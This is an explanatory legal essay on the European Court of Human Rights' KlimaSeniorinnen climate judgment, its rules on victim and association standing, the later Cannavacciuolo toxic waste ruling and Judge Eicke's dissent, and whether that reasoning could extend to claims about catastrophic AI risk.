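# The KlimaSeniorinnen climate ruling and whether its reasoning extends to AI risk

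## The Swiss climate case and the human rights rules behind it

On 9 April 2024, in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had breached the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) by doing too little about climate change. It was the first time the Court had found a breach on that ground. The Court sits in Strasbourg and enforces the Convention, a 1950 treaty, against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe.

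The Court also said that climate change differs so much from its earlier environmental cases that it needs a "tailored approach", and commentators disagree about whether the ruling can guide cases about anything else. One candidate is catastrophic AI risk, the risk of death or irreversible harm on a very large scale because someone misuses advanced AI or people lose control of it. As with climate change, private firms and their customers create much of the danger, a great many other people bear it, and states have the power to regulate it. Whether these similarities matter in law depends on the rules the Court applied and the facts of the case.

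### The women and their complaint

The association KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (Senior Women for Climate Protection Switzerland) has more than 2,000 members, all women living in Switzerland. Their average age is 73, and close to 650 are 75 or older. Four members also applied to the European Court of Human Rights in their own names. Ruth Schaub, born in 1931, wore a pacemaker and had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in August 2015. She died before the Court gave judgment. Marie-Eve Volkoff Peschon had heart trouble and stayed at home with the blinds down when it was very hot. Bruna Molinari had asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which the heat made worse. Marie Budry also had asthma, though she had never seen a doctor about the heatwaves.

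The applicants began their argument to the Court with figures on who dies in hot weather. According to these figures, Switzerland had almost 1,000 additional heat-related deaths in the summer of 2003, and 80% of the people who died in that heatwave were over 75. In August 2018 there were 185 such deaths, nearly 90% of them among older women.

They then turned to Swiss climate law, which set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, had reported that industrialised countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40% over that period to hold warming to about 2°C. Switzerland narrowly missed even its own target. Its emissions in 2020 were about 19% below 1990 levels, partly because of a mild winter and the pandemic, and the average reduction between 2013 and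 2020 was only about 11%. In June 2021 voters rejected a new law with a binding target for 2030.

The dispute began on 25 November 2016, when the association and the four women wrote to the Swiss government and three federal authorities under it. They asked for steps, including the preparation of new legislation, to bring domestic emissions at least 25% below the 1990 level by 2020 and at least 50% below it by 2030. The federal department responsible for the environment rejected the request in April 2017, saying that the women wanted general rules to reduce emissions worldwide, not a decision about their own legal position.

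The Federal Administrative Court agreed in November 2018. It reasoned that climate change affects everybody in some way: heat also endangers infants and city dwellers, ticks and mosquitoes will carry disease into new areas, and forestry, farming and winter tourism will be affected. Women over 75 therefore had no closer connection to the matter than the general public. In May 2020 the Federal Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal, relying more on timing. It expected warming to reach 1.5°C around 2040, and to reach the limit of "well below 2°C" in the Paris Agreement (the 2015 climate treaty) at some later date. It accepted that a potential victim can sometimes bring a claim, but only where the threat has a certain intensity, and it thought this threat was too distant to qualify. It said the women should pursue their aims through democratic politics.

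The women had spent more than three years in the Swiss legal system without getting a ruling on whether Switzerland's climate targets were good enough. They applied to the European Court of Human Rights in November 2020.

### What the Strasbourg court decided

The Swiss government told the Court that parliament and the voters are better placed than judges to balance the interests involved in climate policy. It also said that no established method existed for calculating a country's carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide it can still emit for a given chance of keeping warming below a given limit. Eight other governments intervened, including those of Ireland, Italy and Norway, and all urged restraint. Norway argued that the Court was not "a supervisor of society-wide policy decisions". Any of these governments might one day have to defend against a claim over AI risk, and could make the same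 kind of objection just as effectively.

The association still won. By sixteen votes to one, the Court found a breach of Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private and family life, as Agence Europe reported in *European Court of Human Rights rules for first time on state responsibility*. Switzerland had left critical gaps in its climate legislation. It had not quantified its national emission limits, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had not acted in good time or consistently. The Court found a separate breach of Article 6 because the Swiss courts had not engaged seriously with the association's case. The Court did not prescribe a percentage by which emissions must fall. Switzerland has to work out the measures, and the Committee of Ministers, where the member states' governments sit, supervises the result, as the Council of Europe explained in *Three climate change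 rulings from the European Court of Human Rights*.

The Court, however, declared the four women's complaints inadmissible because none of them met the especially high threshold it had set for individuals in climate cases.

Tim Eicke, the British judge, voted against finding a breach of Article 8. He thought the majority had gone beyond interpreting the Convention and had in effect legislated, by creating a duty to fight climate change that had no basis in the text or in the states' intentions. He also feared that the majority's new route for associations to bring cases would let in complaints about general policy. His dissent is awkward for anyone who hopes to use the judgment in an AI case, since extending the new duty to another risk would take the Court further in the direction he thought impermissible. But the other sixteen judges all found a breach of Article 8.

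### The Convention rules that matter here

Article 2 of the Convention protects life. Article 8 protects private and family life and the home, and over several decades the Court has read it to cover pollution that seriously harms people's health or quality of life. The women in the Swiss case invoked both articles. The Court decided the case under Article 8, which it interpreted as including a right to effective state protection from the serious adverse effects of climate change. It made no separate finding under Article 2.

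Human rights limit what a government may do to people, but the Court has long held that states also have positive obligations, which are duties to act to protect a right, including against harm by private parties. The human rights scholar Stoyanova (2024) explains that these obligations rest on the idea that people's fundamental interests would have been better protected if the state had acted. Positive obligations were essential to the Swiss case because private parties heat most of the buildings and drive most of the cars in Switzerland. The government was at fault for the rules it had made, and failed to make, for those parties. An AI claim would need the same kind of duty, since private companies build most frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models.

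The margin of appreciation, the room for choice that the Court leaves to national authorities, determines how strictly the Court reviews a state's performance of such a duty. Where the margin is wide, a state loses only if its policy falls clearly short. Governments in the Swiss case asked for a wide margin throughout. Latvia argued that the international consensus on the need to tackle climate change widened the margin, because it left each state to strike its own balance between competing interests. The Court instead allowed a reduced margin on whether to commit to fighting climate change and what aims to set, and a wide one on the means. Switzerland may therefore choose between, for example, a higher fuel tax and stricter building standards, but it has much less freedom to choose a weak target.

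Article 34 governs who may complain that a state has breached its obligations. An applicant must have victim status, which means that the alleged breach must affect the applicant personally and directly. This requirement rules out the *actio popularis*, a claim that someone without such a stake brings in the public interest. The Swiss authorities relied on a similar rule in Swiss law when they turned the women away.

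The rule is sensible when a factory poisons one valley, but it works less well when a danger reaches the whole population, because the more widely a harm spreads, the harder it is for any one person to show that they are affected more than others. The Court kept the ban on *actio popularis* and addressed this problem through association standing, the right of an organisation to bring a case on behalf of affected people without being a victim itself. The association could therefore win even though the Court did not accept any of the four women, all of them members, as a victim. The Court framed the conditions for climate cases specifically, and much of the later dispute about the reach of the judgment concerns this framing.

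Article 6, the right to a fair trial, includes a right of access to a court for anyone with a genuine dispute about their civil rights. Under this article, the Court criticised the Swiss judges for passing over the scientific evidence and for never properly examining whether the association had standing. National judges would hear an AI claim years before it reached Strasbourg. If the same reasoning applied, they could not dismiss the claim as political without giving convincing reasons.

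Applicants must go to national courts first. The Strasbourg Court is not a court of first instance, as it explains in its guide *Focus on climate change*, and it lacks the capacity to establish basic facts in large numbers of cases. On the day of the Swiss judgment, it rejected *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, a climate case against 33 states. The applicants had not tried any legal avenue in Portugal, and the Court saw no grounds in the Convention for extending the other 32 states' jurisdiction to people outside their territory, according to its notice *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*.

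The Swiss judgment also carries weight partly because the Grand Chamber gave it. Most cases that raise a substantial issue are decided by a Chamber of seven judges. The Grand Chamber has seventeen judges and takes cases that raise serious questions about what the Convention means. It can receive a case when a Chamber gives it up before judgment, as happened here in April 2022 with no objection from either side, or when a party asks it to reconsider a Chamber's decision. Its judgments are final, and Chambers follow its interpretation of the law. A Chamber hearing an AI case would therefore treat *KlimaSeniorinnen* as authoritative, but it could still hold that the judgment does not cover AI, or it could send the case to the Grand Chamber.

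### The AI claim

Suppose that an association or a few individuals write to the government of a European state, saying that its failure to regulate frontier AI exposes them to catastrophic risk. They ask for specific measures, such as compulsory safety tests before a company releases a model or a licence for the largest training runs. The government declines. They take the case through the national courts, lose, and apply to the European Court of Human Rights under Articles 2 and 8 within four months of the final decision. They complain that the state knew of a danger, had the power to reduce it and did too little, not that it built anything dangerous itself.

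Both grounds the Swiss courts relied on would come up again in an AI case, and they would probably be stronger. Heatwaves kill old women at a higher rate than other people, but a loss of control over AI might threaten everyone alike, so it is hard to say which group could claim to be at greater risk than the general public. The four women could also produce medical certificates about what the heat had already done to them. No AI catastrophe has happened, so an AI claimant would have to argue from smaller incidents and forecasts.

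The defendant would have to be a state. Article 34 allows complaints only about breaches by states that are parties to the Convention. Companies owe no duties under it, so the Court would reject an application against OpenAI or Google without considering its substance. A company's conduct can matter only as something the state should have controlled. Under *Duarte Agostinho*, people will normally have to proceed against the state where they live. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, is not a party to the Convention. A claimant in Lyon would therefore be suing France over models that companies train mostly in America, and would have to show that French regulation could make a difference.

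American claimants can sue AI companies directly. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that frontier AI poses catastrophic risks to the public. The nonprofits asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices, not on human rights, and accuses the companies of practices that create a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

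News and web searches in early December 2026 found no pending or decided European case on catastrophic AI risk, though they could have missed an unreported application in the Strasbourg court's database. The closest thing to one was a complaint about OpenAI, announced on 3 December 2026 by ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation that had submitted comments to the Court in the Swiss case. The complaint is addressed to the Special Procedures of the UN Human Rights Council, independent experts who can take up allegations against companies but cannot give binding judgments. It concerns the greenhouse gas emissions of OpenAI's data centres and what human rights responsibilities the company has for climate change.

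## Why the Court said climate change needed its own approach

The European Court of Human Rights gave its reasons for the tailored approach before it considered whether the women or their association could complain. It began, in paragraphs 410 to 413, with the limits of its own role. Fighting climate change mostly takes legislation, which in a democracy is the job of parliaments and governments, and judges cannot do it for them. But the Court added that democracy is more than the will of the majority, and that it could not ignore a threat that governments themselves recognised and had done too little about. It also observed that the question of who may sue over a collective problem affects the separation of powers. The Court returned to this concern later in the judgment, because a rule that let everyone sue would have moved much of climate policy into the courts.

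In paragraph 414 the Court said that its earlier environmental judgments could guide it only "up to a point". It then compared those cases with KlimaSeniorinnen.

### The ordinary environmental case

The familiar environmental cases concern a particular source of pollution or nuisance, such as the Taranto steelworks in *Cordella and Others v. Italy* (2019). Because the source is in one place, the Court can say with reasonable certainty who is exposed to it and can usually determine whether it caused the harm they complain of. The Court can also identify what the authorities did or failed to do, because the state can act at the source, for example by making the operator fit a filter or by closing the plant.

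The older rules on who may complain work well for cases of this kind. The Court considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether the applicant has a sufficient link to it and sometimes how near the applicant is to the source. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation*, a study of the Court's environmental case law, describes *Fägerskiöld v. Sweden*, in which a complaint about wind turbines failed because the noise and light reflections were not serious enough. Even so, it was clear where the noise came from and who could hear it.

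### The differences the Court found

The Court said in paragraph 416 that climate change has no single or specific source. Greenhouse gases come from many places, and the harm comes from their combined total. The legal scholar Reich reports in *Human rights as procedural due process in climate mitigation policies* that Switzerland's territory produced 0.09% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2023. Nobody could trace Bruna Molinari's breathlessness in a heatwave to the emissions from one Swiss boiler, or even from all of them.

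The second difference is that carbon dioxide is not toxic at ordinary concentrations. Unlike dust from a steelworks, which harms the people who breathe it, carbon dioxide does damage across borders by warming the planet. As Reich explains, a tonne emitted anywhere on Earth has almost the same effect on the average global temperature, so an applicant's distance from the source, which can decide a pollution case, is irrelevant in a climate case.

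Thirdly, the chain from emissions to injury is long, and it is hard to predict when and where its effects will occur. In paragraph 417, the Court explained that accumulated emissions warm the climate, warming brings extreme weather, extreme weather brings heatwaves, droughts and storms, and these can lead to wildfires, floods and landslides. Reich adds that a given emission takes about ten years on average to have its full warming effect, and that the change in climate is largely irreversible for a thousand years after emissions stop. Whole populations suffer the consequences, though some people suffer far more than others.

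The fourth difference is that the earlier cases often involved an activity that a state could label dangerous and regulate. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from industry, energy, transport, housing, construction and farming, which the Court called basic activities of human societies. A government therefore needs policies for whole sectors rather than just for particular installations. It can organise some protection locally, for example against heat, but the Court thought such adaptation could never be enough unless emissions also fell.

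Fifth, the remedy must therefore be very large in scale. Decarbonising an economy takes coordinated action and investment by public bodies and private firms, and individuals will have to share the burden. The Court called climate change "polycentric", a legal term for a problem with so many connected parts that a decision about one affects the others. Judges usually cite polycentricity as a reason not to intervene. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* attributes that view to courts in the United Kingdom and the United States, which have left climate policy to elected governments. The Strasbourg court instead treated it as a reason to adapt its rules.

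The Court justified a separate approach partly by pointing to the effects of climate change on future generations. The Convention protects people who are alive now and within a state's jurisdiction. People born later will probably bear a heavier share of the consequences, but they have no part in today's decisions, and there is a risk that decision-makers will put short-term interests first at their expense. In paragraph 420, the Court treated this weakness in the political process as an added justification for judicial review. A similar argument could be made about any danger whose harms fall mainly on people who cannot yet vote.

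Finally, the main sources of emissions and the best ways of cutting them depend on a country's economy, geography and population, so the Court could not write one climate policy for all 46 members. In the same paragraph, 421, it accepted that climate change may pose "existential risks for humankind" in the longer term. This was a concession, and the Court's argument relies little on it. Its point was that even a danger on that scale involves short-term conflicts of interest, which democratic institutions have to weigh up, with courts overseeing them. These paragraphs mention severity and irreversibility, but most of the differences concern the structure of the problem: how many sources it has, how the harm travels and how much of society has to change. Showing that AI could be even more destructive than climate change would therefore not be enough to establish that it needs the same treatment.

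In paragraph 422, the Court concluded that because of these differences it would be "neither adequate nor appropriate" to transpose the existing environmental case law directly to climate change. It would draw some inspiration from the old principles and develop an approach suited to the new problem. The word "directly" leaves room for the old case law to remain relevant, and the Court cited it throughout the rest of the judgment.

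### Reasons for new rules, and facts that make them workable

Paragraphs 414 to 422 explain why the old rules did not fit climate change. The later passages on climate science and carbon budgets serve other purposes. In paragraphs 427 to 436 the Court drew on evidence, chiefly the IPCC's reports, to establish as facts that climate change threatens human rights and that states can do something about it. In paragraphs 550 and 569 to 573 it used the carbon budget, or an equivalent way of quantifying emissions, as part of the standard for judging what Switzerland had done.

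The Court separated the first two steps. In paragraph 434 it said that the reasons in paragraph 422 require a tailored approach, and that this approach must then take the scientific evidence into account. The steps are also logically separate. Suppose a danger threatens everyone and has thousands of sources and a complex causal chain, but scientists disagree sharply about how likely it is. The rules made for steelworks would fit that danger no better than they fit climate change. The disagreement would, however, leave a court unable to apply any new rules, because it could not tell whether the danger was real or whether the state had done enough.

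The Court did not keep the two kinds of consideration fully separate. It mentioned scientific knowledge in paragraph 413, before listing any differences, and its discussion of future generations relied on the UN climate convention, under which states have undertaken to protect the climate for them. It later cited both the special features of climate change and the states' own commitments as grounds for its new rules on standing. Still, the two kinds of consideration bear on different questions, and a claim about AI could fail on either.

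Frontier AI may turn out to resemble a steelworks, with a small number of companies training models in data centres that a regulator could visit and license. The Court would then have little reason to depart from its older rules. The claimant could still win, because those rules also impose duties on states, but *KlimaSeniorinnen* would no longer be the main authority.

The danger could also be diffuse. Many developers, users and governments would contribute to it, none of them decisively, and the harm would arrive through a series of events that nobody can predict in detail. That is much closer to the situation in paragraphs 416 to 419, so the argument for a tailored approach would be stronger. But the claimant would also need settled facts about the danger and a standard for measuring the state's performance, and both are harder to supply when the danger is diffuse and unpredictable. A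 claimant who failed here would be worse off than one who failed at the first step, because the older case law would not fit the claim either.

Sceptics may be right that AI has no equivalent of the IPCC, and that may be enough to defeat the argument for extending the ruling's reasoning to AI. But it does not show that the Court's older rules suit AI.

### What became easier and what became harder

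The Court's tailored approach helped applicants in two respects and hurt them in a third, so a tailored approach does not necessarily favour them.

The separate approach helped the applicants on causation. A country's emissions are only part of the cause of any heatwave, so the link between the government's failings and a person's suffering is more tenuous than in a case of local pollution. The Court accepted this and did not require strict but-for causation, meaning proof that the harm would have been avoided had the state acted. The approach also helped on association standing. Under earlier case law, an association could not rely on damage to health under Article 8, because it has no health of its own. The Court kept that principle but let the association bring the claim as a representative.

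The Court was stricter with individuals. In some other fields, it lets people complain as potential victims if they belong to a class that a general measure puts at risk. In paragraph 485, it refused to apply that case law to failures to combat climate change because the class would include virtually anybody. It instead set an especially high threshold, which the four women could not meet. It did not change the rules for individuals who complain of a specific loss or injury they have already suffered.

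Both rules on standing address the same dilemma. A generous definition of victims would let the whole population challenge general policy, but under a narrow one even obvious government failures might never reach a judge. The Court's compromise would suit an organisation in an AI case, whereas an individual might do better under the ordinary rules, even though those are strict about future harm.

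The Court also refused to adapt some rules. Winter (2024), in *Climate Protection before the European Court of Human Rights*, identifies two innovations in the climate rulings of April 2024: the collective right of action and an ambitious set of positive obligations. Winter, who had acted as counsel for some of the interveners, contrasts these with two claims that the Court rejected. It would not let individuals sue on the basis of concerns shared by a whole generation, and in *Duarte Agostinho* it refused to extend jurisdiction across borders. The applicants in that case had argued that serious, lasting and foreseeable effects across borders were a special feature that justified an exception. The Court replied that almost anyone in the world could then invoke the Convention, and that states could no longer foresee the extent of their obligations.

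### How new the approach is

Many commentators called the judgment groundbreaking. Winter sees it as a development of the case law that the Court justified by treating the Convention as a "living instrument", to be interpreted in light of present conditions. The Court has long used that idea and has never limited it to environmental cases, so in principle it could also support new rules for AI.

Others attribute the novelty to climate change itself. *KlimaSeniorinnen and the Choice Between Imperfect Options*, Reich's post on the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog, describes the facts as "categorically different" from those of the earlier environmental cases. In the later chapter, Reich observes that the Court appealed "time and again" to the specific features of climate change when it decided who could sue. If the difference is one of kind, it supports what one commentator calls climate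 exceptionalism, the view that climate change justifies legal rules that do not apply to other risks.

Stoyanova, in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and the Question(s) of Causation* (2024), doubts that climate change differs so sharply from the Court's earlier environmental cases. In Stoyanova's reading, the Court keeps switching between two causal links when it compares them in paragraphs 415 to 422. The first is between the source and the harm, and Stoyanova accepts that this link may well be more complex for climate change. The second is between the measures a state could take and the removal of the danger, which was never simple in the older cases either. A government faced with a polluting factory can tighten the permit, pay for better equipment, inspect more often or rehouse the neighbours, and it is seldom obvious which of these the Convention requires. The difference may therefore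 be one of degree. Stoyanova still agrees with the Court that it could not simply apply its old case law to climate change.

The judgment contains some support for this reading. The Court said in paragraph 418 that greenhouse gases do not come only from activities that could be labelled dangerous. Yet in paragraph 509 it decided, with little hesitation, that climate complaints under the right to life fit best in an older category of cases, those about activities that can by their very nature endanger life. The listed features are also not obviously unique to climate change. FTB Chambers' commentary *Developing boundaries of human rights in environmental claims* suggests that the rationale might apply to other widespread pollution, such as plastics in the oceans.

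*The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* makes the fullest case for continuity. It grants that the Court broke with precedent on causation and on association standing. The rest of the judgment, it argues, respects four limits that come from the earlier environmental cases:

- Harm counts only if it is severe, specific to the victims, close in time and worse than what people ordinarily put up with.
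- The Court does not adopt a strong precautionary principle.
- A state is not at fault for missing a target if it took appropriate measures.
- Substantive duties stay narrow.

The argument assumes that judges care a great deal about consistency with their own case law, which seems right, while allowing for occasional departures. The two exceptions are also large. Without them, the association could not have brought its complaint, and the Swiss government might have won by pointing to the country's tiny share of global emissions.

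The disagreement matters for AI because it affects what a claimant would have to prove. If climate change differs from a polluting factory only in degree, AI falls somewhere on the same scale, and a court could adjust its rules to fit. If it differs in kind, the claimant must show either that AI is the same kind of danger as climate change or that it deserves its own approach. The text supports a middle position, because the Court described "fundamental differences" feature by feature, so other dangers can be compared with climate change on each one.

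Darian Pavli, one of the sixteen judges who found a breach of Article 8, discussed the ruling on 17 June 2026 in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny*. Pavli still sits on the Court but was writing extrajudicially, so the article has no legal force, though it shows how a member of the majority understands the ruling. Pavli answered the criticism that the Court had let an association speak for people who could not qualify as victims themselves by saying that a unique challenge called for unorthodox solutions: "Business as usual does not apply neatly when dealing with a planetary crisis." Pavli conceded that the high threshold for individuals is "rather unique in our case law", but said that little about climate change is ordinary. The Court has maintained that threshold since 2024, using similar arguments to deny standing to individuals in cases against Italy, Germany, Austria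 and Norway.

These remarks suggest that climate change is a special case, but Pavli also pointed out that the treatment of associations has precedents. Legal systems often create collective remedies, such as class actions, for harms spread thinly over many people, including in competition, consumer protection, data protection and environmental law. In Pavli's view, individual and association standing complement each other, and the interests of future generations support the arrangement but need not be its main justification. Since none of those other fields involves a planetary crisis, an AI claimant could fairly argue that diffuse harm, which many dangers share, justifies association standing, even if the strictness towards individuals owes more to the scale of climate change.

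## The view that the ruling is confined to climate change

The best evidence for the view that the ruling is confined to climate change came less than ten months later, when a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights refused to apply one of the judgment's central rules to a case about toxic waste. The rule concerns who may complain, which the court considers before it examines what the state did wrong. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court set one test for individuals and another for associations, and it justified both by features of climate change. If neither test applies to other dangers, an AI claim would probably be rejected at that stage.

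### The test for individuals

The ordinary victim test would exclude almost nobody from a climate case, so in paragraph 487 the Court added two requirements. The applicant must be intensely exposed to the effects of climate change, with significant consequences for her. There must also be a pressing need to protect her individually, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

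Judges applying this "especially high" threshold consider, among other things, how likely the effects are, how soon they will come, how long they will last, whether the risk is local or general, and what makes the applicant vulnerable. A woman might qualify if neither medicine nor cooling could keep her heart condition stable in a heatwave.

None of the four Swiss women qualified as a victim. The Court accepted that heat is especially dangerous for older women, but it held that belonging to a vulnerable group is not enough. Schaub, Volkoff Peschon and Molinari had medical records, and the Court accepted that heatwaves had affected their quality of life. But it found that none of them had a critical condition that the measures available in Switzerland, or their own reasonable precautions, could not relieve. On the Court's reasoning, precautions such as Volkoff Peschon's blinds and air conditioning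 counted against an applicant because they suggested that she could manage the danger. The Court found Budry's statement too general and saw no demonstrated link between her asthma and the heat.

The Court justified the test only with reasons about climate change. A later court could still apply it to another danger that threatens everyone, but an AI claimant would have little reason to ask for it.

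### The test for associations

An AI claimant would want to rely on the Court's rule for associations. Part of the reasoning behind that rule is quite general. The Court said that when people face complicated administrative decisions, an association may be their only means of defending their interests. It had made the same point years earlier in a Spanish case.

The rest of the reasoning is closely tied to climate change. The Court described climate change as "a common concern of humankind", a phrase from the UN climate convention. It said that collective action may be one of the few ways to give a voice to people whom today's decisions will harm later. It also relied on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives environmental organisations wide access to the courts and that nearly all the Council of Europe's members have ratified. An association can bring a climate case if it meets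 three conditions:

- It is lawfully established in the country concerned, or has standing to act there.
- It pursues a dedicated purpose, in line with its statutes, of defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people in the country, including against threats from climate change.
- It is genuinely qualified and representative to act for people who face specific threats or adverse effects from climate change to their lives, health or well-being.

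The Court also considers factors such as whether the association is non-profit, how it governs itself and whether letting it sue would serve the proper administration of justice. The association need not show that any of the people it represents would qualify as a victim. KlimaSeniorinnen met the conditions easily, and the Swiss courts' refusal to hear its members helped its case.

These conditions would be easier to apply to AI than the reasons behind them. If "advanced AI" replaced "climate change" in the conditions, an established digital rights organisation might satisfy all of them. But AI has no counterpart to the Aarhus Convention, so a court could not say that almost every member state had already accepted the value of such organisations as litigants. The Court also limited its conclusion. In paragraph 498 it referred to "specific considerations relating to climate change", and in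 paragraph 499 it considered it appropriate to let associations sue "in this specific context".

### Toxic waste in Campania

In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights had to decide how much weight to give those phrases. For decades, criminal groups, companies and residents had dumped, buried and burned waste, much of it hazardous, in Campania's Naples and Caserta provinces. The area, known in Italy as the *Terra dei Fuochi* (Land of Fires), covers ninety municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants, roughly half the region's population. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988. In 1997 an informer told a parliamentary commission that people were systematically burying hazardous waste there, but the state kept his testimony secret until 2013. Studies found raised rates of several cancers in the area.

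Residents, relatives of residents who had died, and five local associations complained to the Court. The Chamber found that Italy had breached Article 2 because it had not responded with the diligence that such a serious danger required. About 4,700 people had similar applications pending, so the Chamber used the pilot-judgment procedure, in which it identifies the structural problem behind many cases and indicates what the state should do about it. It gave Italy two years from 30 April 2025, when the judgment became final, to introduce measures including a comprehensive strategy, independent monitoring and a single public source of information.

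The associations themselves lost. They had argued that they had publicly denounced the dumping for years and that their founders and members lived in the affected municipalities. The Chamber acknowledged their "vital function" as watchdogs but applied the older rule that only human beings can suffer harm to life and health. It also saw no reason why the members could not apply in their own names, as other residents had done.

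The court then explained why *KlimaSeniorinnen* did not help the associations. It said that the Grand Chamber had allowed associations to represent affected people because of the special features of climate change, and had limited this to that context (paragraph 220). It said that the Italian case was "plainly not concerned with the issue of climate change" (paragraph 221), and it found no other special considerations or exceptional circumstances that would let the associations act for their members without specific authority.

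This is a serious obstacle for an AI claimant. Toxic waste is an environmental problem, it harms a very large population, and the Aarhus Convention covers it. If an association cannot rely on the climate rule there, its chances in a case about AI look poor. ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) also concludes that the lenient test for associations applies only in the "strictly defined area" of climate change. Two of the seven judges in the toxic waste case, Eicke and Raffaele Sabato, had also sat in the Swiss case, and both voted to turn the toxic waste associations away. Eicke had dissented in the Swiss case, but Sabato had been in the majority that found against Switzerland, so at least one judge who supported the climate ruling accepted a narrow reading of it.

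### Whether the line is artificial

Two judges wrote separately to criticise this distinction. Frédéric Krenc had voted with the majority, because the residents could bring their own applications and the Chamber had not asked them to prove that the pollution had made them ill, but he expressed "a certain bewilderment". He argued that pollution on this scale also has diffuse effects, since nobody can trace its boundaries with certainty or exclude harm to later generations, who will also bear part of the cost of cleaning up. He thought that an association which has represented its members before the national courts should be able to continue in Strasbourg. It can pool costs and expertise, and it spares the Court separate applications from perhaps hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked the Court to set out the exceptions in general terms instead of granting them case by case.

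Krenc's explanation of how the distinction arose supports the confined view, though he did not intend it to. In his account, the Grand Chamber relaxed the rule for associations because it had tightened the rule for individuals. If it had only tightened the rule for individuals, hardly anyone could have brought a climate case. The two tests go together, and where the ordinary rules allow individuals to bring a case, as they did in Campania, the reason for allowing associations to do so is weaker.

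Georgios Serghides, the only judge who voted to admit the associations, argued that waste pollution shares the special features of climate change. An AI claimant would have to make the same kind of comparison. Pollutants build up in the food chain and in breast milk, so the harm may last for generations. Rivers and winds carry them across borders, and they injure people through a complex chain of effects. A lasting solution needs new policies across several sectors, private investment and changes in what people buy and throw away. Serghides added that the Grand Chamber had decided the case before it without ruling out special considerations in other cases. The other six judges did not accept his argument, but they did not explain what was wrong with the comparison.

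Commentators have also been critical. Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues*, calls the distinction flawed and points out that the Grand Chamber drew on the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty, when it designed the test for climate associations. It is odd to base a test on environmental law and then deny it to environmental litigants. ClientEarth, which intervened in both cases, describes the rulings as conflicting and reads the Chamber as implying that complex, large-scale pollution is not a common concern of humankind.

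The critics are right that the line between climate change and other environmental harm is hard to defend in principle. A woman in Caserta who breathes smoke from burning tyres needs an organisation to litigate for her as much as a woman in Geneva who suffers in a heatwave. But the rule can be arbitrary and still apply, and Krenc himself called paragraphs 220 and 221 "unambiguous".

Another observation by Sefkow-Werner is stronger evidence against the confined view. The Chamber accepted that the pollution in Campania had no single source and, in line with *KlimaSeniorinnen*, relaxed what the residents had to prove about causation. It also drew on the climate judgment when assessing whether the risk to their lives was serious and imminent. The Chamber thus kept the rule on associations' standing for climate cases but used other parts of the reasoning in a case about waste. *Cannavacciuolo*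 is good authority for confining that rule, but it offers little support for confining the rest of the judgment.

### What the Chamber could and could not settle

*Cannavacciuolo* is one Chamber's interpretation of a Grand Chamber judgment. Other Chambers will probably follow it, and an association that brought an AI case today should expect paragraph 220 to be cited against it. The Grand Chamber did not review *Cannavacciuolo*, which became final three months after the Chamber gave judgment. It remains free to read its own judgment differently in a later case.

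The facts also limit what the Chamber decided. It did not have to consider a danger about which no individual can complain, because residents of the listed municipalities could complain and did. Paragraphs 220 and 221 are also hard to reconcile. After saying that the new rule on associations was for climate change only, the Chamber asked whether anything else justified an exception, which would have been pointless if climate change were the only possible justification.

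The established exceptions are narrow. The leading example is *Centre for Legal Resources on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu v. Romania* (2014), in which the Court let an organisation complain on behalf of a man who had died before it applied and had never authorised it to act. Krenc summarised the exceptions as covering victims who have died without heirs or who are too vulnerable to act. A healthy adult who worries about AI is in neither position. A Chamber could admit an AI association without contradicting *Cannavacciuolo*, but it would have to identify a new special consideration and explain why none applied to the toxic waste in that case.

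### Judge Eicke's objection

A court has less reason to extend a rule if its legal basis is weak. Much of Judge Eicke's opinion, annexed to the climate judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, concerns the legal basis for association standing. Article 34 lets a non-governmental organisation apply if it claims to be a victim itself. In *Asselbourg and Others v. Luxembourg* (1999), the Court held that Greenpeace's Luxembourg branch could not claim to be a victim of pollution merely because its office was near a steelworks. The branch could only represent its members, as a lawyer represents a client.

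Eicke thought the majority in the Swiss case went much further. It let an association speak for its members "or other affected individuals" without requiring any of them to be a victim. Since the majority also accepted that climate change may affect everyone, Eicke concluded that it had created a basis for *actio popularis*, despite saying it was avoiding one.

Eicke would have considered an exception for associations if it were clear that no individual could ever meet the victim test, and he thought this was true of complaints about a state's failure to cut emissions. But the majority had turned the four women away for lack of evidence, which implied that an applicant with better evidence might succeed. If so, the exception was not needed, and Eicke called the result "the worst of both worlds".

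Eicke also doubted that the Court could do the work it had taken on. Switzerland's 2022 report to the UN climate bodies was 297 pages long, and a team of 21 specialists had reviewed its previous submissions. The Court has no comparable capacity. Its member states had also repeatedly declined to adopt a protocol on the right to a healthy environment, and Eicke inferred that they had left the right out of the Convention on purpose. He would have found only a breach of Article 6 and, "at a push", a procedural breach of Article 8.

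The majority's reasoning offers a reply to the charge that it allowed an *actio popularis*. The majority granted the association standing only as a representative. It also refused to hear abstract complaints about a general decline in living conditions, and said it must consider the effect on a particular person or group. On this point it was stricter than the Aarhus Convention, which presumes that a properly established environmental organisation has a sufficient interest.

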